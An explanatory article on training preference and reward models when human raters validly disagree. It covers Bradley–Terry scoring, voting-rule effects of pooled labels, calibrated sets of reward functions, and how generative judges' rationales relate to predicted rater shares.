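# Learning preference models from rationales and labels when raters validly disagree

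## What preference models, labels and rationales are

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two responses to a prompt a person or population prefers. Developers mainly use preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for turning a language model into an assistant that people find helpful. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers first fit a preference model to comparisons pooled from many crowdworkers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the preference model. A preference model that outputs a score is usually called a reward model.

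Developers work from comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer from scratch.

### One training record

A full record of one comparison has the fields below. The prompt and the gist of the two responses come from a real case in a dataset analysed by Zhang, Wang and colleagues in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). The label, the reason and the identifier are invented.

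| Field | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | x | A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet |
| Two responses | A, B | A: physical discipline is not an acceptable way to correct a pet. B: a list of ways that the response presents as acceptable |
| Label | y | A |
| Rationale | r | "Hurting an animal to train it is wrong, and the answer should say so." |
| Rater identifier | none | 0417 |

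The label is the rater's recorded choice, and the rationale is the reason for that choice, stated in words by a person or a model. In formulas such as p(y|x), the probability of label y given x, x stands for the prompt and both responses.

Real records often contain less than this. Raters commonly mark their preference on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but as Lambert explains, developers then reduce it to a choice of A or B before training. The choice is also only relative, so both responses may be wrong and the label then marks the less bad one. Written reasons are uncommon. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists critiques in natural language among the richer kinds of feedback that few projects use extensively. Published data can also omit the individual raters' judgments. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied originally appeared with these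 judgments merged, and the team released the separate judgments with the help of the datasets' creators.

### From labels to a score

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score s and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between the two scores:

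P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not as an absolute measure of quality.

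To build such a model, as Lambert sets out, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and one response into a single number. They then adjust the whole to minimise this loss, averaged over all records:

loss = −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected))

With natural logarithms, if a model scores A one point above B, its loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training with this loss is a form of logistic regression on score differences.

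If 73 out of 100 raters choose A for the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.73, which again means a gap of about one point. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general version, in which a label may be a fraction averaged over several raters and the loss measures how far the prediction is from that fraction. A gap of one point could describe 100 people who would each choose A about 73% of the time, or 73 who would always choose A and 27 who would always choose B.

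The fitted score then serves as the target for training the language model. The model produces responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser raises the probability of responses that score well. In the version that *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) states, the quantity to maximise is the average of

s(x, response) − λ log [π(response | x) / π₀(response | x)]

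where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood at the start, and λ sets the price of departing from it. If training has made some response ten times as likely as before, the logarithm is 2.3, and with λ at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. The penalty matters because the score is a stand-in for what people want. Lambert and colleagues note that RLHF is known to over-optimise its reward models, so that the language model's output goes on shifting with no further gain in score.

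A label records which response a rater preferred but not why, which a rationale could explain. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry training uses the fact that response A won but has no information about which of A's qualities made it win. If the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the fitted model may reward detail and politeness everywhere, including in comparisons that raters decided for other reasons.

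### The generative judge

A generative judge is a language model that writes a rationale and then states a preference. The simplest kind is a general-purpose model that is prompted to judge, with no special training. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the model to compare two answers impartially, starting with a short explanation, ignoring the answers' length and order, and ending with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Other judges are trained for the task, and *RightDiff* (2026) classes these separately from both prompted judges and models that output only a score.

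A model that gives its verdict as a letter can still produce a numerical reward. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), including the letter A at the point where the verdict belongs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The term "generative reward model" also covers models that write no explanation before the verdict, such as the one in *GRAM* (2025), which learns to predict the letter directly.

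*CAMEL* (2026) describes the trade-off between scalar models and written judgments. Scalar models are efficient and stable, but they output a number without an explanation. A written judgment lets a reader see grounds for the verdict, but each additional token takes more compute. The written grounds are useful only if they are related to the verdict, which the format alone does not guarantee. Asking for impartiality suits a question with a better and a worse answer, but on the question about the pet, any verdict other than a tie favours some raters over others. Whether that is a fault depends on why the raters disagree.

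### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes choose the wrong label by mistake, as when a rater who prefers answer A about the pet clicks B at the end of a long shift. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The interviewees tended to attribute errors to good-faith mistakes, caused by tiredness or by shortcuts such as judging by keywords. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement caused by such mistakes as noise, meaning variation that obscures the true label.

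Raters can also differ in what they believe about the facts. Suppose two raters both want a dog to live without fear. One thinks that a light smack teaches quickly and that the dog soon forgets it. The other thinks that it makes dogs anxious and aggressive, so the two choose different answers even though they share a goal.

Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Two raters might agree on all the effects of smacking a dog. One believes it is wrong to cause an animal pain for the owner's convenience and wants the assistant to say so. The other believes the decision is the owner's and wants the assistant to answer the question.

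Only the disagreement over values is valid, meaning that the raters' labels differ because their values differ and neither rater has made a mistake. A label is a mistake if the rater would take it back by her own standards. The tired rater would correct her label if she saw the two answers again. The raters with contradictory beliefs about dogs cannot both be right, so one of them has chosen against his own aim. He would change his label if he saw good evidence, because what he wanted for the dog favours the other answer. The raters who disagree over values would both keep their labels after a second look, whatever facts they learned.

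This holds only if the raters were asked to report their own preferences. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries were instructed to rely solely on their own opinion and to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests. Other projects give raters pages of rules about what to prefer. A rater who breaks those rules to follow her own taste has made an error as Harvey and colleagues define it, which is a failure to follow instructions.

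Values in this broad sense include tastes, which account for much of the disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to factors such as the length or complexity of the response or an underspecified prompt. Errors in the responses, which some raters miss and others weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the sampled cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. These causes are the researchers' own interpretations of why the raters disagreed. When three of the researchers independently classified the same fifty cases from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6).

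Some disagreements are hard to classify. When a user tells an assistant to pretend to be a database server, one rater may expect a description in the first person and another a working command prompt. This is closest to a difference of belief about what the user meant, but nobody can ask the user. Harvey and colleagues use a single category, subjectivity, for labels that depend on values, feelings or beliefs, so their scheme does not distinguish the two raters who disagree about dogs from the two who disagree about right and wrong.

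Asking the same rater again some weeks later helps expose slips, since a slip should not recur reliably. Few papers report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Repeating the question would not distinguish beliefs from values, since a person can hold either for years. A written reason might help distinguish them if the rater mentions the fact she is relying on.

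### Reasons and labels as probabilities

Two rules of probability connect rationales to labels. In an invented example, 100 raters judge the pair about the pet, and every reason they write concerns either the animal's welfare or the directness of the answer.

| Reason given | Chose A | Chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's welfare | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Directness of the answer | 15 | 35 | 50 |
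| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The chain rule says that the probability of two things together is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. The share of raters who cite welfare and choose A is 0.45. Starting from the reason, half the raters cite welfare and 90% of those choose A: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. Starting from the label, 60% choose A and three quarters of those cite welfare: 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. In symbols,

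p(r, y|x) = p(r|x) p(y|x, r) = p(y|x) p(r|x, y)

Both orders are always correct as arithmetic, although they give a model different things to learn.

Marginalising means averaging a prediction over all the possible values of an unknown variable, weighted by their probabilities. For example, half of the raters might cite welfare, with 90% of them choosing A, and the other half might cite directness, with 30% of them choosing A. The probability that a rater whose reason is unknown chooses A is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is the share of all raters who choose A. Real rationales are sentences with too many possible wordings to list, so in practice one samples several and averages the resulting predictions.

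Even a generative judge that imitated these raters perfectly would give a misleading answer if it wrote only one rationale. Its probability for A would be 0.90 after a rationale about welfare and 0.30 after one about directness, while the probability for the raters as a group is 0.60.

The table does not show why a rater's reason changes the prediction so much. Thinking about the animal's welfare may lead people towards A, so that a rater who had not considered it would be more likely to choose A once she had. Or people who care a great deal about animals may both choose A and write about welfare, in which case their values, which the record leaves out, produce both the label and the reason. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for such unrecorded influences on preferences. Under this second explanation, the sentence about welfare mainly indicates what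 kind of person wrote it, and reading it to the 35 raters who chose B for its directness would change few of their labels. The counts in the table would be the same under either explanation, so they cannot show whether a model that learns the reason has learned what led to the choice.

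## Deciding what the model should predict when raters disagree

In the example about the pet, 60 of the 100 raters chose A and 40 chose B. If none of them made a mistake, a developer training a preference model on their labels has to decide what counts as a correct prediction.

### Four targets

The model could predict one verdict, such as "A is better", taken from the majority, an expert or the developer. It could predict the rater share, the fraction of the rater population that would choose A, here 0.60. It could predict each rater's own verdict. Or the developer could train a set of scoring functions, each of which always takes a side, and weight them so that 60% of the votes go to A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) calls a set whose votes match the rater shares pairwise calibrated.

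| Target | Prediction about the pet | Useful for | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | A | Questions of fact, rules that the developer sets | The size of the minority |
| Rater share | 60% choose A | Spotting contested questions, estimating public opinion | Who dissents, and whether the same people dissent elsewhere |
| Each rater's verdict | Rater 0417 chooses A | Personal assistants, deciding whose views count | Little, if the data identify the raters |
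| Set of scoring functions | Functions with 60% of the weight choose A | Producing several answers, each from a consistent viewpoint | Which real raters hold which view |

A developer who can predict every rater's verdict can count them to find the share of raters who prefer each response, and that share gives the majority verdict. The majority verdict isn't enough to recover the share, nor is the share enough to recover individual verdicts. But the more detailed targets need more data. Estimating a share takes several raters per pair, and predicting individual verdicts takes many labels from each rater.

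### What a single score does with mixed values

Developers often pool the labels and fit one Bradley–Terry score without deciding what it should predict when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell) proves that if raters' choices depend on hidden context, such as their values, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule orders candidates by their average share of the vote against each rival. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any response any score.

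Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. Each row below gives the share of raters who prefer that row's response to each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | | 0.4 |

A beats each rival with 60% of the vote, but the model ranks B first because B has the highest total win rate. When the loss is minimized, each response's predicted win rates have the same sum as its win rates in the data, so a response with a higher total gets a higher score. Solving for the scores gives about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. It also predicts 78% for A over C, where the true share is 60%, and 82% for B over C, where all raters prefer B.

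B may still be a sensible choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. But the developer has adopted a voting rule without deciding to, and the rule has odd properties. B beats A only because raters also compared them with C, which is no rater's favourite. Raters can also gain by lying. If half of the majority falsely marked C above B, B's total would fall to 1.1 and A would come first.

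Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college. A single score would still rank responses by average benefit if the unrecorded differences between raters added the same kind of random variation to every response. That is unlikely here, because information about the grant matters far more to some students than to others. The paper also proves that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone.

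The same paper tests a case where the unrecorded difference is the labelling standard. Half of the comparisons in a dataset from Anthropic record which response was more helpful, and half record which was more harmless. The team trained models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the unsafe response for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained on the helpfulness half for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

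To fix this, the team trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, which can be wide when raters apply different standards. Judging each response by the bottom end of its distribution cut the rate to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Judging by the average of the same distributions gave a rate of 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model's. So the gain came from judging responses cautiously, which the distributions made possible.

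### Matching the shares with several scoring functions

Two scoring functions would reproduce all the shares in the A, B and C example. One ranks A > B > C and carries a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks B > C > A and carries 0.4. In general, Halpern and colleagues measure how well a set of functions fits by the average of

(weight of the functions that prefer A − share of raters who prefer A)²

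over prompts and pairs of responses. A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if this average is at most ε.

The number of scoring functions needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of raters. If a developer could copy the scoring functions of k raters drawn at random, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, this bound is 0.01, or a typical gap of ten percentage points.

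Real scoring functions are hidden, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known rater shares. The paper therefore uses a greedy method, which trains one reward model on the shares, trains the next on the remaining error, adjusts the weights and repeats. On four datasets, sets of two to four models usually had lower error on new prompts than the best possible model that always predicts the majority preference.

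Predicting one verdict is a weak baseline. On a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, a model that always picks a side has a squared error of at least 0.16 against the rater share, while a model that outputs 0.60 has none. The experiment shows that the set beats this baseline, but it doesn't compare the set with a model that predicts the rater share directly. The set's distinctive benefit is that a developer can train a separate assistant on each function. The developer can then show users several answers, pick the assistant that suits a user's stated preferences, or sample among the assistants in proportion to their weights.

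The functions can match the shares perfectly without corresponding to any real group of people, so they may be wrong about which response people like best. If every pair among three responses splits 50 to 50, half the raters might rank A > B > C and half C > B > A, which makes B nobody's favourite. But the shares would be the same if half ranked B > A > C and half C > A > B, which makes B the favourite of half the raters.

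### What raters disagree about

The choice of target matters only where raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of diverging preferences in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, into ten categories. MultiPref has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. A case can have several causes, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
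|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement is about style. A user who wants a shorter answer can ask for one, so little is lost if the developer chooses a default length. Disagreements about refusals are closer to a conflict of moral values, and how often they occur depends heavily on the prompts. They are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to elicit harmful answers, and rare in HelpSteer2.

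Few datasets have enough raters per item to estimate with any precision the share who would choose each label. *DICES Dataset* is an exception. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They recruited for a balance of age, gender and ethnicity, and removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each answered 16 questions per conversation, about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns. A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

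An expert's label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert was stricter in most of these cases. On 30% of all conversations, the expert's label was unsafe and the majority's was safe, and on 4% the labels were reversed. These percentages come from a deliberately difficult sample, in which people were trying to provoke the chatbot. The team also says it cannot fully separate sincere differences from rater error.

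### Whether reward models register the disagreement

In principle, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every rater's label should be less confident about divided pairs, since its loss is lowest when the probability it predicts for a response equals the share of raters who preferred it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. When trained on merged labels from MultiPref, the model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where raters agreed and 0.80 on pairs where they diverged. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.66, so the model became less confident on both kinds of pair but its confidence still barely distinguished them.

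Generative judges had the same problem on MultiPref. A prompted language model that was allowed to declare a tie still picked a winner in 73% of the pairs with high agreement and 74% of the divided ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in divided pairs (57%) than in pairs with high agreement (65%).

The team then trained models to predict a distribution of scores, using all the labels and the strength of each preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of these scored 0.62 at recognising pairs that divided raters in MultiPref and 0.65 in HelpSteer2. The ordinary models scored slightly below 0.5. The text of a prompt and its responses therefore contains some information about whether raters will disagree, but these models detect it poorly.

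Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, compared a reward model's probabilities with estimates of the share of people who would prefer each answer, using 150 pairs from six datasets. The correlation was 0.80 on the 44 pairs whose prompt had a single correct answer and 0.57 on the 106 whose prompt allowed several, such as a question about the best season of the year. Each estimate was the average of three annotators' guesses about how many people out of ten would prefer the answer. The result therefore shows that the reward model departs from informed guesses about opinion, which is weaker evidence than a poll would give.

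To improve the fit, the team asked a larger language model for ten judgments of each training pair and calculated a margin m, which is 1 if the ten are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected) − m)

so the reward model has to put a wider gap between two responses when the simulated raters agree. The correlation on prompts with several good answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and stayed at 0.80 on the others. This is a modest gain on a small test, and it relies on one model's varied outputs to stand in for a population.

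### Whether keeping the disagreement improves the trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect on the final language model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Raters scored the same response differently in about 85% of cases.

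The team prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of their outputs. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on average, compared with the same models without this training. Averaging the ratings of each response reduced it by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, using one rater's score by 0.146, and keeping only responses with unanimous ratings by 0.039.

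The paper's headline result is that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging, which like majority voting reduces each response to one number, did about as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for keeping individual ratings. Keeping only unanimous responses may have done poorly partly because it discards most of the dataset. Even the condition that kept every rating included only those that passed quality checks, which removed about a quarter of the recruits, according to the extended version of the paper (2025).

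The experiment compared the methods only on low toxicity, as judged by a language model, so it cannot show which method best represents what the raters wanted. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, which is a reason to care who the raters are. A rater share always describes a particular population, so changing the mix of raters changes the model's target.

### What the raters are there to do

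The right target depends on why the developer consulted raters, so none of these experiments can settle the choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer has time to judge. OpenAI described its InstructGPT project in these terms and favoured raters who agreed with its researchers. The natural target for the model's prediction is then a single verdict, because any departure from the developer's view counts as an error.

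Raters' labels can be evidence about a fact. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, the majority of many independent raters will usually be right if each rater is right more often than not, so the model can predict a single verdict. If the question is whether a community finds a word offensive, the fact the developer wants is how opinion divides, so the model should predict the share of raters who find the word offensive, or learn a set of scoring functions that reproduces that share.

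Under the authority model, raters help decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. This role doesn't determine what the model should predict. Majority rule is familiar and would give one verdict, but a persistent minority may have a claim to more weight than it would get that way. Predicting each rater's verdict lets the developer put off deciding how to weigh them the longest. Coyne's example is jury learning, which models every rater and lets the developer choose which groups sit on the jury and in what proportion.

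The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check when they are all trying to match the developer's judgment or a fact, but it penalises valid raters when they are reporting their own values. A developer who asks raters about community standards defeats the purpose by dismissing those who disagree with the company's staff. Dismissing raters whose own answers are unstable does not raise the same problem.

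### The case for a single verdict

An assistant usually has to give one answer, and a rater share of 0.60 does not determine which one. Someone still has to choose a rule, such as following the majority or refusing whenever a sizeable minority objects. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested topics a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

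Coyne gives two further reasons to let the developer decide. First, a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks to people, so it doesn't need anyone's permission to choose a formal tone over an excited one. Second, a company that makes the decisions itself is clearly responsible for the result. If it instead credits its raters with the decisions while quietly overruling them, it can shift the blame for harm while keeping control.

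Raters' expertise matters too. In the safety study by Aroyo and colleagues, a majority vote would have passed 30% of the conversations that an expert had marked unsafe. An expert's verdict should count for more when most people would overlook the danger, but when the complaint is that a remark is insulting, the expert has much less claim to overrule the people it might insult. Coyne likewise argues that developers should seek binding input from the public on politically controversial questions, because deciding themselves would impose the views of a few people on everyone else.

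These are good reasons for an assistant to follow one rule, but weaker reasons to train the preference model on merged labels. A developer can later turn a predicted share of raters into a verdict, but cannot recover the share from the verdict. The main argument for collecting only one label per pair is cost. A budget of 10,000 labels covers 10,000 pairs once or 2,500 pairs four times, and for questions with a correct answer, covering more pairs may well be better.

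## Choosing how to factorise rationale and label

A developer who collects rationales as well as labels has to decide in what order the model should produce them. The model can write a reason and then choose a response, or choose first and explain afterwards. It can also begin by picking a kind of rater to imitate. Each procedure uses a different factorisation of the joint probability p(r, y|x) of a reason and a label, which is a way of dividing that probability into pieces for the model to learn.

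### Three ways to write the same probability

- Rationale-first: p(r, y|x) = p(r|x) p(y|x, r)
- Label-first: p(r, y|x) = p(y|x) p(r|x, y)
- Rater-conditioned: p(r, y|x) = Σᵥ p(v) p(r, y|x, v)

In the rater-conditioned factorisation, v is a rater's value type, the unobserved values that influence both her label and her reason. The model samples a type with probability p(v), the fraction of raters who belong to it, then generates a reason and a label as a rater of that type would. Using the same p(v) for every prompt assumes that the developer assigns prompts to raters without regard to their values.

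For a perfect model, the rationale-first product p(r|x) p(y|x, r) and the label-first product p(y|x) p(r|x, y) are equal, because both equal p(r, y|x) by the chain rule. This follows from the definition p(y|x, r) = p(r, y|x) / p(r|x) and the same definition with r and y swapped. The definitions apply only to rationales and labels with nonzero probability given x, since otherwise they divide by zero. Summing the rationale-first product over all rationales gives p(y|x), the first factor in the label-first product.

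An invented example illustrates all three. Response A is short and correct, while B is long and contains a small error. Sixty percent of the raters value brevity and 40% value thoroughness. Those who choose B know about the error and think the extra detail is worth it, so no rater has made a mistake. The table gives the chance of each answer within each group and among all raters.

| Label and reason | Prize brevity (60%) | Prize thoroughness (40%) | All raters |
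|---|---|---|---|
| "A, it is short" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| "A, it is correct" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "B, it is thorough" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The last column is a weighted average, so the entry for "A, it is short" is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. The rater share for A is 0.44 + 0.30 = 0.74.

A rationale-first model writes "it is short" with probability 0.44, "it is correct" with probability 0.30 and "it is thorough" with probability 0.26, and the rationale determines the label. A label-first model chooses A with probability 0.74. It explains A by shortness 59% of the time and by correctness 41% of the time, and it always explains B by thoroughness. A rater-conditioned model samples one of the two rater groups with 60–40 odds, then samples from that group's column. Each line of the table has the same probability under all three models.

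### One rationale reports one rater

In this example, the reason completely determines the label. Nobody who writes "it is short" chooses B, for instance. So even a rationale-first model that has learned the table perfectly gives A a probability of either 1 or 0 once it has written a reason. That probability is 1 in 74% of runs and 0 in the other 26%, so a single run amounts to asking one randomly chosen rater.

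To estimate the rater share, the developer has to run the model repeatedly and average the results. With n independent runs, the standard error of the estimate (its typical error) is √(0.74 × 0.26 / n).

| Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

A label-first model that has learned the same table gives 0.74 straight away, before it has written a word of explanation.

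If the reason leaves some doubt about the label, averaging the label probabilities takes fewer runs than counting final verdicts to reach the same precision. In the earlier example about disciplining a pet, 90% of raters who cited the animal's welfare chose A, as did 30% of those who cited directness. After 100 runs, the standard error is 0.03 with averaging and 0.05 with counting. In the brevity example the probabilities are 0 and 1, so the two methods are the same.

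Several runs are often combined by taking the majority verdict. In the brevity example, the majority of 15 runs is A about 98% of the time, and the majority of 100 runs is A almost always. The output no longer reflects the 26% of raters who prefer B. Extra runs make the majority vote more stable but do not bring it closer to 0.74.

### Why the same method works for arithmetic

Suppose the prompt is to multiply 17 by 24. One person adds 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Another adds 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168. Both get 408. The probability of 408 is 1 after every valid rationale, so a single valid rationale gives the same probability as the average over all of them.

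Writing out the steps also helps the model, because it can then use 340 and 68 instead of having to produce the product in one step. A majority vote also makes sense here, because dissenting runs contain mistakes, which the developer wants outvoted.

So the case for writing a rationale first depends on whether people with different sound reasons would reach the same answer. Many preference judgments combine a question where they would with one where they wouldn't. Careful checking can settle whether B contains an error, but whether the extra detail makes up for the error depends on the rater. A judge could write out its check of the facts and then give a probability that a rater would think the detail makes up for the error, without first arguing for one side.

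### What judges do when they write reasons

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how language models spread their probability over possible verdicts, with and without writing a brief explanation first. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared, the standard deviation of its verdict fell from 0.114 without an explanation to 0.012 with one. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.331 to 0.186. The spread shrank for both models on both benchmarks and in every format the team measured.

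Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge committing to one line of reasoning, and note that the same narrowing improves results on numerical problems. The effect of explaining first on judging varied with the format. When judges scored responses and the team used the average of the score distribution, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. When judges only named the better response, the smaller models were much less accurate without explaining first. Prometheus-2-7B, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

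The MT-Bench accuracy figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous, so they show whether explanations help a judge find an agreed answer, but not how well it predicts human judgments when people disagree. The team also generated only one explanation per prompt. Averaging over many might have restored some of the lost spread.

Developers at Anthropic had the same problem when they trained an assistant on a language model's judgments. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a feedback model compares two responses against written principles. When it reasoned step by step first, its reasoning usually contained an explicit choice, so the resulting probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. The team restricted these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the trained assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

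The limit makes each judgment less confident but does not recover the rater share. In the brevity example, a run that favours A would give 0.60 and a run that favours B would give 0.40. The average would be 0.74 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.40 ≈ 0.55, which would make a clear majority look like an almost even split.

### Reasoning about the raters

A rationale can also analyse how opinion divides. A model might write that A is shorter and accurate, that most readers will like that, and that perhaps a quarter will want the fuller answer. The model is then estimating the share of raters who prefer A, a single number that every sound analysis should approach. This makes the task more like arithmetic, although the model has to know something about the raters.

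In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. They compared asking a model what proportion of people would choose a label with asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. The stated proportion was closer to the real one than the counted one in 92.5% of controlled comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items that strongly divided raters. Counting was better at finding the majority label. The results on proportions are weaker evidence against sampling than they look, because a model that follows an instruction to give the most likely label should return the majority label every time. Asking it to answer as a randomly chosen rater would have been a fairer test.

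Reasoning before stating the proportion improved ordinary chat models' estimates in 70% of comparisons on the divided items. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned long reasoning by practising on problems with checkable answers, did better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18%. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which an R1 model and a chat model disagreed. In 85% of them, the R1 model focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them alike, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may teach a model to look for one, which would explain the result.

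On the divided HelpSteer2 pairs, the average miss was 0.27 for chat models without reasoning, 0.20 for chat models with reasoning and 0.24 for the R1 models. When the prompt included worked examples, all three figures were about 0.28. All of these results are worse than a constant guess of 0.50, which would have missed by at most 0.17 because the researchers had selected pairs on which between a third and a half of raters took the minority side. The models were not told that the pairs were divided, but recognising divided pairs is much of what a developer would want them to do.

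Another way to avoid committing to one label is to write a reason for each. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) gave people a passage and a statement and asked whether the statement was probably true, probably false or could be either. This task is known as natural language inference. At least ten people labelled each of 122 items and explained their choices. The researchers then prompted a version of GPT-3 to predict how the labels would divide, with an explanation for each possible label before or after the prediction.

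Predictions were broader when the model explained first, with an entropy of 0.90, than when it explained afterwards, with 0.62. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and its maximum over three labels is 1.10. But explaining first hardly improved accuracy. The average distance from the true distribution was 0.60 when the model explained first and 0.63 when it explained afterwards, a gap well within the variation between test sets. Sixteen extra examples without explanations did slightly better than either, at 0.585.

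Some of the breadth came from implausible or inaccurate explanations, which Jiang and colleagues found for 32 of the 70 items they checked. The model gave the labels with these explanations an average probability of 0.19, while people had given them 0.10. Requiring a model to explain every label can therefore make it overestimate how many people would choose a rare one. A related study, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), found that a GPT-3 model named more possible labels when it explained first than when it explained afterwards. It named the most when it wrote no explanations.

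### How errors spread in an imperfect model

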